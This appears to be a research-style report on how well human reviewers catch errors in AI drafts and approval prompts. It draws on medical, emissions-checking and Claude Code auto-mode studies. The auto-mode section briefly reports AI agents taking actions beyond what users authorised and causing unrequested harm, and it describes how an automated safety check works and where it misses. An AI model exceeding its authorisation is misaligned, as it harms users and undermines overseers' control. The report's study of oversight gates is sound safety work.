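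| Content of the reply | Clinicians | AI drafts without special training or prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| Treatment plan | 19% | 82% |
| Coordination of care, such as a promise to get in touch | 45% | 78% |

The drafts came from three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers. The figures are approximate because the model that sorted the content was not perfectly accurate, but the gap is still very large. The models nearly always gave an answer where a clinician would often have asked a question. Dartmouth's announcement describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and was worried about constant nausea. The AI's draft discussed adjusting to the medication through diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant. A reviewer could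 check every statement about diet in the draft and still not think to ask about pregnancy.

The model's frequent promises of contact also matter, because the clinic has to keep them. "We'll reach out after we receive the results" commits someone there to a call that the patient may wait for, but the model can write that sentence without anyone having scheduled the call.

A prompt that described the types of content clinicians use raised the share of drafts with symptom questions from 2% to 26%. But 94% of those drafts gave a medical assessment without waiting for the answers. The charity's tool could make the same mistake if Marsh asked how many playgrounds were in "the poorest part of town". A good press officer would ask which district she meant before answering.

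### When reviewing costs more than writing

In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, the doctors took an average of 52.0 seconds to write an answer and 27.9 seconds to deal with a draft they could edit directly. They edited only 23.6% of the drafts, and those took 50.2 seconds each, about as long as writing an answer. The other drafts must therefore have taken about 21 seconds each, so nearly all the time saved came from drafts the doctors left unchanged. Giving the model instructions to fix a draft took even longer, at 85.3 seconds.

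The drafts the doctors edited may have been for harder questions, which would also have taken longer to answer from scratch. Even so, if a tool saves time only when reviewers leave its drafts unchanged, they have a reason not to edit them.

Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the Dartmouth study, suggests in the university's announcement that editing 75% of a draft may take more time and energy than writing the message from scratch. He guesses that drafts will bring substantial benefits only when doctors have to change less than 30% of the content. No experiment has tested either threshold, and the amount of text changed reflects only part of the reviewer's effort, because it can take ten minutes to find out that one digit is wrong.

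Checking a research-based email can take longer than writing one, even if the draft turns out to need no changes. Somebody who writes to Marsh from scratch knows where the playground count came from because she looked it up, while a reviewer has to find the source, understand it and decide whether the tool's email reports it correctly. If the source is hard to find, the reviewer might work faster by ignoring the draft and writing her own.

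Now suppose the charity gives its reviewer one seven-hour day for all 200 emails. She has just over two minutes for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, she needs almost 17 hours. Correcting the drafts puts her further behind, so she can finish only by accepting more of them as they are. Even a hardworking, honest reviewer can end up doing this if she starts approving drafts that are "not completely wrong" instead of only those that are right.

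The charity could avoid this by timing a few careful reviews before the campaign and setting the number of emails accordingly. At five minutes each, one person can review 84 emails in a seven-hour day. If the campaign is workable only at 30 seconds per review, it has too many emails for the reviewers to check carefully.

### When approval removes the need for a label

Approving a message can change who is responsible for it and what the law requires, even though the wording stays the same. The FCC's ruling on text messages depended on whether a person triggered each one. A new European rule requires more of the reviewer.

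Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to label text they produce with AI and publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, such as politics, health and public services. The requirement doesn't apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Both conditions are necessary, according to guidelines from the European Commission (2026).

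The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of questions and answers, defines human review as "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, so a quick click doesn't count. Editorial control means that a responsible editor has the authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds, which include fact-checking. Correcting the spelling is not enough. Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

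The rule covers only published text. Under the guidelines, text counts as published only if a fairly large and indefinite number of unrelated people can read it. Private correspondence doesn't count, even when it is professional. If the charity were in the EU, its individual emails to journalists would therefore probably need no label under Article 50(4), whether or not anyone had reviewed them. A press release on its website about playground closures would probably need one, unless it met the conditions for the exemption. The Commission's examples include an AI-written summary, on a newspaper's website, of an article about a town council's decision.

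The exemption also covers only the text the reviewer examined. The law firm Stephenson Harwood warns that any material change AI makes after sign-off undoes the exemption. A fingerprint of the approved text would show whether the text had changed, but not whether the reviewer had read it.

A separate rule, Article 50(1), could apply to follow-up messages. It requires companies that provide AI systems to design them so that people in a direct, two-way exchange with the system are told they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A tool that answers Marsh's questions by itself would seem to be covered. The duty doesn't apply when the AI communicates through a human intermediary. A press officer who reads and sends each answer is plausibly an intermediary, but it is less clear that someone who clicks "approve" on a hundred unread answers is one.

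### Who takes the blame

An approval record can show a court or a journalist who accepted a message, but it can also make that person look more in control than she was.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human in a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame. This protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it, even though the person had little control over what happened.

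One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control-room light led operators to believe a valve had closed when it was stuck open. Another is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable information. The operators and pilots made mistakes, but blaming the accidents on human error draws attention away from the people who designed the equipment and decided how others would work with it.

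The charity's reviewer could end up in the same position. Her manager gives her two minutes for each email, and the screen doesn't show that Eastmoor transferred five playgrounds. She approves the draft, and Marsh publishes a story about closures that never happened. The log includes the reviewer's name, but not the name of the manager who set the deadline or the developer who designed the screen.

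Removing the reviewer's name would make things worse, because Marsh needs someone who can explain the mistake and correct it, and the software can't take responsibility. Without a named approver, the charity can blame the tool, and the vendor can blame the charity's settings. A reviewer who knows that her name will be on the decision also has a reason to read carefully, and a better argument for refusing when her manager wants the emails sent. Medicine already works on this principle. Sharma and colleagues write that licensed practitioners, not AI systems, are ultimately responsible for medical advice, though they also want clearer rules on liability.

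Elish's argument is a good reason for looking beyond the name in the log, but not for leaving the name out. It is fair to hold a reviewer responsible for an error if she had the evidence, the time to examine it and the authority to refuse. If she lacked any of these, much of the responsibility belongs to whoever set up the gate that way. The charity should therefore log what the screen showed her, how many emails were waiting and who set the deadline, as well as who clicked "approve".

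## How often reviewers catch errors in AI drafts and data

To find out how many errors reviewers miss, researchers plant errors in some of the drafts or figures they give them, then count how many of the wrong ones the reviewers stop or correct.

### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

The closest test of an outreach gate comes from medicine. In 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore-Washington area to review AI-drafted replies to 18 messages from fictitious patients. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it, much as the charity's reviewer can, but no reply reached anyone.

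Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors in four of the drafts. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

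The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with each of four errors in AI drafts, which puts the detection rate between 25% and 35%. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without any edits, and only one doctor corrected all four errors.

Some doctors also edited drafts without correcting the errors in them. For each faulty draft, at least 13 doctors left the error in, but no more than nine sent the draft unedited, so at least four changed something else and still sent the error. The charity's log would record those drafts as edited, which would look like evidence of careful review.

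In a survey after the task, 95% of the doctors called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Since 19 of the 20 doctors had sent at least one faulty reply, at least 17 trusted the tool after passing on its errors. Most of the drafts were fine, and a doctor who misses an error has no reason to think less of the tool that made it. The charity therefore can't use its reviewer's confidence to measure how well the gate works.

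Biro and colleagues suggest that the many good drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant, and that overworked doctors may welcome any tool that might lighten their workload. Their experiment didn't test either explanation, because every doctor saw the same mixture of good and bad drafts.

The study is also small. If five of 20 doctors catch an error, the true rate among similar doctors could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. The doctors all worked in one region, though at 13 different sites, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. They may have read less carefully than they would for a real patient, or more carefully because researchers would see their answers. The summaries of the study also give no false alarm rate, so they don't show whether the one doctor who corrected everything also changed drafts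 that were right. Guo and colleagues found that clinicians adopt few drafts in everyday use, so a doctor may discard a faulty draft for reasons unrelated to the error before it can reach a patient.

The doctors caught omissions at about the same rate as objective errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). This is unexpected given the previous section, because an omission should be harder to spot than a wrong word. Two of the four errors were omissions, in which the draft failed to tell a patient about a possible emergency. With 20 doctors and four errors, the study could easily have missed a real difference. These omissions may also have been easier to spot than most, because the patient's own message described the symptoms and the doctors were trained to recognise them.

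The charity's reviewer has no such help with the Eastmoor email, which leaves out the handover of five playgrounds to a housing association. The passages attached to the draft don't mention the handover either. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, argues that finding an omission like this requires redoing the work the tool was supposed to do.

An automatic checker is unlikely to catch the errors that reviewers miss. Fox and colleagues tested eight ways of using a language model to check medical notes against transcripts of the consultations. They measured how often each method scored a flawed note below an otherwise identical good one, where guessing would give 0.5. The results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 when the researchers had added or altered something, and from 0.50 to 0.63 when they had removed a fact.

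### Checking figures against their source

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment on a task closer to checking claims. They recruited 2,784 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a sentence stating one of the company's figures "according to the AI", and the participant had to say whether it was correct.

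The researchers wrote the figures themselves instead of using an AI, imitating errors that language models had made in earlier work, so they could control exactly what was wrong with each one. They put the evidence and the rules for deciding which figures counted on the same screen as the claim, so nobody had to follow a link. The first three tables served a separate purpose, described below, and the results cover only the other seven, four of which had a wrong figure.

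How many errors participants caught depended heavily on the type:

- When the AI's figure contained a slip such as two confused digits, participants caught it 82% of the time.
- When the figure was in the table but belonged to another year or another category of emissions, they caught it about 77% of the time.
- When they had to apply one of the rules to see that the figure was wrong, they caught it 31% of the time.

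For instance, the rules required each figure to cover the whole company and to be an absolute amount, not a percentage. The charity's tool made a similar error when it subtracted the three playgrounds under repair from Eastmoor's 14 to get 11. The reviewer can see the 14 and the 3 on the page, but to reject the 11 she has to know that a council still runs a playground while repairing it.

Participants also rejected correct figures because they lacked the knowledge to judge them. The AI's figure for a table from BlackBerry was right, but to recognise this, participants had to understand two methods of counting the emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% accepted the figure.

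This limits what the charity can expect from showing the source passage beside each claim. Doing so saves the reviewer a search and lets her catch most copying errors, although participants still missed about one in five. It helps much less when a claim misinterprets its source.

### What made people accept or reject a figure

Beck and colleagues randomly varied three features of the task. Two of the results contradict common advice about how to keep reviewers alert.

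Of the changes tested, making it slightly more work to reject a figure made the clearest difference. Half of the participants only had to mark the figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the correct one. The second group rejected fewer figures, apparently because accepting them took less effort. They missed more of the wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the first group, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took.

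So the extra work made people readier to accept whatever they saw, without making them worse at telling right from wrong. Even when accuracy doesn't change, the mix of errors can change in a way that matters to an operator, because accuracy counts a false alarm and a missed error equally. Suppose that 50 of the charity's 1,000 claims are false, and that making the reviewer supply the correct figure lowers her detection rate from 80% to 70% and her false alarm rate from 20% to 10%. She now stops 95 fewer true claims, and her accuracy rises from 80% to 89%, but five more false claims reach journalists. Whether the charity should welcome that depends on how much harm a false claim does.

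The study used the first three tables to test whether early experience of a tool affects how people treat it later. The AI's figures for these tables were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how people judged the remaining seven figures. Starting a review with a few obvious mistakes to put the reviewer on guard may therefore achieve little. But the whole task took most people only about nine minutes, so the study can't show how carefully someone checks after approving a hundred correct emails in a row.

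Half of the participants could win a 75 pence bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%, but they did no better than the rest. The bonus may have been too small, or people may already have been doing their best. Catching the rule errors also depended on knowledge, which a bonus can't supply.

Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of them answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with more negative views caught more of the wrong figures. They also rejected more of the correct ones, but they were more accurate overall. The researchers didn't assign these attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed from enthusiasts in other ways that affected their accuracy.

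Another reason not to conclude that the charity should choose its most suspicious employee as the reviewer is that four of the seven scored figures were wrong. A reviewer who rejected all seven without looking would have been right 57% of the time, compared with 43% for one who accepted them all. Suspicious reviewers therefore had an advantage in the experiment, but suspicion would be much less useful to the charity if only one in 20 of its claims is false.

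### When a chatbot gives wrong advice

Emissions figures have one right answer, which is shown on the screen. Other experiments have tested how people respond to wrong AI suggestions when they have to use their own judgment.

A randomised trial registered as *Trust or Verify?* began in June 2025. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and diagnosis, reports that the trial involved 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in using AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult or ignore a language model's suggestions. One group received the suggestions unaltered. For the other group, the researchers put serious clinical errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. The graders didn't know which group a physician belonged to.

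Physicians who received the faulty suggestions reasoned less accurately. AI-Rx, a newsletter on healthcare technology, reports that they scored 14 percentage points lower on average than the group with sound advice, which averaged 84.9%. For the physicians' top-ranked diagnosis, the gap was 18.3 points. The difference comes from the errors. AI-Rx attributes it to exposure to AI, but both groups had access to AI. If the scores cover all six cases, the drop in the three with faulty advice was probably greater than 14 points, since sound advice in the other three would have kept the average up.

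As Sánchez points out, the trial can't show whether training works, because every physician in it had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have done much worse with the same faulty advice. The newsletter's other conclusion, that training doesn't work, is therefore unsupported. The trial does show that faulty advice could still mislead physicians who had 20 hours of training and were free to ignore the AI.

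An experiment on reading mammograms found a much larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating of how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed a new AI product had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the product. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

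When the suggestions were right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%. Radiologists may have noticed somewhat more of the errors than these figures indicate, because they could recognize a wrong suggestion and still choose another incorrect rating. The readings had no consequences for patients, and Sánchez notes that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead even specialists, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in hospitals.

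### Whether people would have missed the errors anyway

Automation bias may not explain all these misses. Beck and colleagues had no group that read the tables without an AI's suggestion, and the published summaries of Biro's study don't describe any doctors who answered the messages without drafts.

In an eye-tracking study of breast screening, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 mammograms with and without an AI that marked suspicious areas. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. The readers missed some of these cancers even without the AI, but the absence of a mark seems to have led them to miss many more. The size of the drop is uncertain because the group was small and the researchers deliberately chose a set of images with an unusual number of AI errors.

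*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a similar pattern in a simulated diagnosis task with 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice helped them considerably, but wrong advice left them less accurate than they had been without any. In that experiment at least, wrong advice led some people to give up answers they would have got right.

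In an experiment Sánchez describes, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. If that holds more widely, part of what people call automation bias is ordinary deference to a confident adviser. The charity's reviewer might be just as likely to accept a figure of 11 playgrounds from a colleague she respected.

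Reviewers can also err by overruling a machine that is right. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that some physicians wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first impression or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial didn't measure any of this.

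Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found a similar pattern in a 2024 meta-analysis of earlier experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, which suggests that adding a reviewer may not improve a good tool. These combined scores don't show how often people catch errors, because they reflect both the errors people missed and the correct answers they made wrong. A gate also has purposes that accuracy scores don't measure, such as letting someone decide that an email shouldn't be sent at all.

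### Whether expertise protects a reviewer

Some evidence suggests that experts are less likely to accept wrong AI output. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment rejected wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agreed with wrong AI output more often. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not that of specialists. Biased output from the model removed much of the benefit. Specialists seem to have relied more on what they already knew, which would limit both the benefit they get from a good tool and the harm from a bad one.

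Other studies have found little or no automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed experiments in which people analysed data with help from an AI that explained its output. Even among studies where the AI made a single recommendation and a person decided whether to accept it, researchers disagreed about whether subject experts were prone to the bias. Ziadeh and Knoche think much of the disagreement arises because researchers describe their tasks poorly, strip them of any real context, or test them on people who would never do that work. Experts doing a familiar job can often reach a decision from the raw data without the AI's explanation, but they lose that advantage when the task is artificial.

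On this view, automation bias should be weakest when experts do something close to their everyday work. The doctors in Biro's experiment were practising primary care physicians answering the kind of message that such physicians get from patients, but they still missed about two thirds of the errors.

The study's patients were invented, so doctors couldn't draw on years of knowing a family, which is part of their expertise in their own practice. The study also had no comparison group of non-experts, so it can't show how much worse people without medical training would have done. Expertise may have helped a great deal and still left most of the errors in place. The radiologist results fit this reading, since the most experienced radiologists did much better than their juniors but still went wrong on more than half of the misleading cases.

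But doctors shouldn't need to know the patient to catch a typing error in a medicine's name or outdated vaccination advice, and at least 13 of the 20 doctors failed to correct each of these errors. Lack of expertise probably wasn't the reason. A doctor who would recognise the mistake if asked about it can still miss it in a polite, well-organised reply if she isn't looking for errors.

The reviewer's area of expertise also matters. The charity might assign the review to its press officer, Tom Reed, because he knows journalists. He would be good at spotting an angry opening or an unwise offer of an exclusive. But he has no special knowledge of how 200 councils count their playgrounds, so for those claims he is in much the same position as Beck's participants facing a rule they only half understood. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its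 output becomes harder to verify. If so, Tom will rely on the tool most for the claims he is least able to check.

### The detection rates side by side

The table lists the experiments that measured how people handled known errors.

| Task | Reviewers | Type of error | Base rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing replies to patients (Biro and colleagues) | 20 primary care doctors | Misspelled medicine, outdated advice, two missed emergencies | 4 of 18 drafts (22%) | 25% to 35%, depending on the error |
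| Checking emissions figures (Beck and colleagues) | 2,784 online participants | Wrong digits | 4 of 7 scored figures (57%), all types together | 82% |
| The same | The same | Figure from the wrong year or category | The same | About 77% |
| The same | The same | Figure that breaks a rule | The same | 31% |
| Rating mammograms (Dratsch and colleagues, in Sánchez) | 27 radiologists | Wrong rating suggested | 12 of 40 images (30%) | 20% to 46%, rising with experience; counts only correct final ratings |
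| Finding cancers on mammograms (eye-tracking study, in Sánchez) | 10 NHS readers | Cancer that the AI failed to mark | Deliberately high | 39%, against 71% without AI |
| Diagnosing written cases (*Trust or Verify?*) | 44 physicians trained in AI | Wrong advice from a language model | 3 of 6 cases (50%) in one group | Not measured; scores 14 points lower than with sound advice |

An average of the last column would be meaningless for several reasons, so someone designing a gate couldn't use it to estimate what share of errors a reviewer will catch.

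The experiments used different definitions of a catch. Beck's participants caught an error by clicking "incorrect", and half of them didn't need to know the right answer. Biro's doctors had to notice the problem unprompted and then rewrite the reply to make it safe. The radiologists had to arrive at the correct rating. A person could easily pass Beck's emissions test and fail the other two with the same knowledge and care.

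The result would also depend on which errors the researchers chose. Beck and colleagues used one digit error, two figures from the wrong place and one rule error, which gives an average detection rate of about 67%. If they had used one digit error and three rule errors of the same difficulty, the average would have been about 44%, with the same people reading the same kinds of table. Weighting the experiments by number of participants wouldn't solve this, because nearly all the weight would go to Beck's online participants and hardly any to the doctors.

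Base rates differ as well, and none of the experiments varied the overall share of wrong items to see how it affected detection. People who find an error in every second item may search harder than people who find one in 50. Real base rates aren't always low. A companion study to Fox and colleagues' paper examined 565 medical notes from three commercial AI products and verified at least one failure in 31.3% of them. But each note contains many facts, so the rate per fact would be much lower. An operator has to compare rates counted in the same unit, since a campaign in which one claim in 20 is false could have a false claim in nearly every fourth email if each email makes several claims.

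The separate rates are more useful than an average because the number of errors a reviewer catches depends on their type, even when her effort and the total number of errors stay the same. Suppose that 50 of the charity's claims are false and that its reviewer performs like Beck's participants, with the source passage on her screen. If 40 of the errors are figures copied from the wrong year or the wrong council and 10 misinterpret a figure, she catches about 34 and misses 16. If the proportions are reversed, she catches about 20 and misses 30.

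## What happens when people approve many requests in a row

The experiments in the last section were short. Beck's participants judged ten figures in about nine minutes, and Biro's doctors answered 18 messages. But the charity's reviewer has 200 emails to review, and by the 150th she has probably approved a long run of good ones. Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's scrutiny as they answer many approval requests. Some of the best evidence on it comes from programming, where people who use AI agents may answer requests all day.

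### One dangerous command in a long session

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, runs commands on the user's computer. In its manual mode, it asks the user to approve or refuse most commands before running them. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on most of its subscription plans to "auto mode", in which a model, rather than the user, checks the commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) sets out the evidence for the change, including an experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

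The testers worked on code in an environment built for the study and answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and an outside research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, because only the text of the prompt had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

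The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. Of the 116 commands that the check allowed, the testers stopped only six, or about 5%. Having the testers review the commands that the check allowed would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943.

The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early on and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate didn't change with the length of the session.

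Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 of them, in which case some of the decline would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, because about five in six testers approved the command even when it came early.

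### What an approval rate of 97% can show

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, although it acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe.

The approval rate alone doesn't show whether a person is catching dangerous requests. Suppose a developer answers 1,000 prompts, 30 of them for dangerous commands, and refuses 30. She may have refused exactly the dangerous commands, or she may have refused 30 harmless ones and approved all the dangerous ones. Her approval rate is 97% either way. The rate is informative only when somebody also knows which requests were dangerous, as in the experiment with the testers.

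Users respond very differently when Claude Code asks them to approve a plan, rejecting 39% of plans. People may pay more attention to a few large decisions written in ordinary language than to many small technical ones, but plans probably also need changing more often than single commands do. A user may reject a sound plan because it made her realise she wanted something else, so the 39% doesn't show how many bad plans users approve.

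In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Over seven months, the reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, though they can't rule out that the agents' code got better. They found that approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. But better AI code would produce the same pattern, and it would also give reviewers less to comment on, so the drop in comments is weak evidence that they were reading less carefully. To decide between the explanations, the researchers would need to know how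 many faults the approved code contained.

### How far the result applies to outreach

Anthropic was arguing for a change to its own product, which is a good reason to want someone else to repeat the experiment. The company reports how many dangerous commands the testers and the check each stopped, but gives no false alarm rate for either.

Anthropic's earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had done more than the user authorised. The August 2026 version may perform differently.

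The testers also had little to lose because they didn't own the code, so they may have read less carefully than people protecting their own work. But they may also have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved commands by hand, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users were working on their own projects, but they had chosen their mode themselves and a model graded the harm, so other differences between the groups could explain the gap.

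False claims in emails should be harder to catch than destructive commands. A programmer can often tell from a command's text that it will delete a database, while a false playground count looks just like a true one. But checking emails is the reviewer's job, whereas each permission prompt interrupted the testers in the middle of another task. These differences make the 13.6% a poor estimate of what she would catch. The decline over a long session is more likely to apply to her, since she too will see one similar screen after another. If she reviews the emails in alphabetical order, the last councils may get the least careful checks.

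The automated check's 89% doesn't carry over either, because of how the check works. Fixed rules first allow actions that could do little damage, such as reading a file. For the rest, a model makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking. If that decision is to block, the model reviews the action again with longer reasoning. It receives the user's request and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, so those can't influence its decision. When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

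This procedure tests whether an action is destructive or goes beyond what the user authorised. It might stop the charity's tool from sending a confidential file to a stranger. It would probably allow an email telling Helen Marsh that Eastmoor runs 11 playgrounds, because the charity asked the tool to email Marsh about playgrounds.

Even within its intended scope, the check can mistake a vague instruction for consent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as authorisation. An outreach tool could similarly treat a staff member's instruction to "get the journalists interested" as permission to offer them all an exclusive. Anthropic wrote that for someone who carefully approves each action by hand, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes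 themselves.

### When standing rules hand the decision back

Standing rules could spare the reviewer some of these prompts, and Yan tested whether they also give better protection. In August 2026, 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 of which were required for the day's tasks. The other seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

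The participants worked under one of three arrangements:

- With per-action approval, they allowed or refused all 18 actions.
- With automated review, a model had sorted the actions beforehand. It let eight run and sent ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones.
- With standing rules, they first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

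| Arrangement | People | Prompts per person | Time spent, including setting rules | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | 34 | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 142 of 238 (60%) |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 166 of 308 (54%) |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 97 of 245 (40%) |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of per-action approval, with a plausible range of 8 to 32 points. The difference between standing rules and automated review was less certain and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants reported feeling in control under all three arrangements, so their confidence was again a poor indicator of how well the gate worked.

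Most of the rules postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. As a result, they received prompts for 199 of the 245 unrequested actions and approved 133. Another 15 ran under "allow" rules, so participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran.

However, the popularity of "ask" can't by itself explain why this group did worse, because per-action approval amounts to an "ask" rule for everything. The difference is that people approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw under standing rules, compared with 40% under per-action approval. At a 40% approval rate, the standing rules would have blocked about 150 of the 245 actions (61%), roughly the same share as per-action approval did.

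Yan's experiment can't show why they said yes more often. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt the risky cases were already under control. Some of the most cautious people had chosen "never" and so saw fewer prompts, which would raise the approval rate among those who remained, but this can't explain the lower total because the 40% in the table includes the actions that "never" rules blocked.

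Approval fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because the group with the most prompts blocked the most. The session also had at most 18 prompts, far fewer than the 50 after which Anthropic's testers did worst. Showing fewer prompts may help over a working day, but in this experiment it didn't make people stricter about the prompts they still saw.

Five of the 18 actions involved contacting other people or publishing something. The day's tasks required three of these: a reply to a dinner host, a message to a roommate and a meeting invitation to a colleague. The other two were a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight and a public post saying that the user was travelling. This is how many people approved them when asked:

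| Unrequested action | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport | 30 of 34 | 37 of 44 | 31 of 31 |
| Post publicly about the trip | 7 of 34 | 13 of 44 | 15 of 31 |

Calling the airport is harmless and may be useful, so approving the call isn't necessarily a mistake. The blocking rates therefore aren't detection rates in the same sense as those in the last section. The result is still relevant to outreach, because a reviewer who asks only whether a message could do damage may approve contact that nobody requested. The thank-you email to Rob Pike also looked harmless and helpful.

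For actions that read private information, a "never" rule would have blocked only unrequested actions, so it wouldn't have interfered with the day's tasks. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only ten chose "never". Choosing "ask" was reasonable because they didn't know what was coming. The charity knows more about its own campaign. If it has decided not to offer anyone an exclusive, it can choose "never" so that its reviewer doesn't face the question 200 times, on a screen where the offer may sound attractive.

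The experiment was a simulation with no real money or messages, and each person spent only about 11 minutes on it. Yan also recruited some of the standing-rules group later than the others, but the result was similar among the people who were randomly assigned originally.

### Repetition and rarity

A long run of approvals could weaken scrutiny in at least two ways.

Habituation means responding less strongly to something after encountering it repeatedly. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents, then surveyed 115. They compare their findings with research showing that people can pay less attention to security warnings after repeated exposure. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking similar and after a while, they said, "I stopped caring". The charity's reviewer could easily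 come to feel the same way, because the approval screen has the same layout for all 200 emails and nothing visibly goes wrong when she clicks "approve".

People can also miss errors because the errors are rare, even in a task that doesn't look repetitive. Psychologists have studied this through visual search, in which people look at a series of images and decide whether each contains a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

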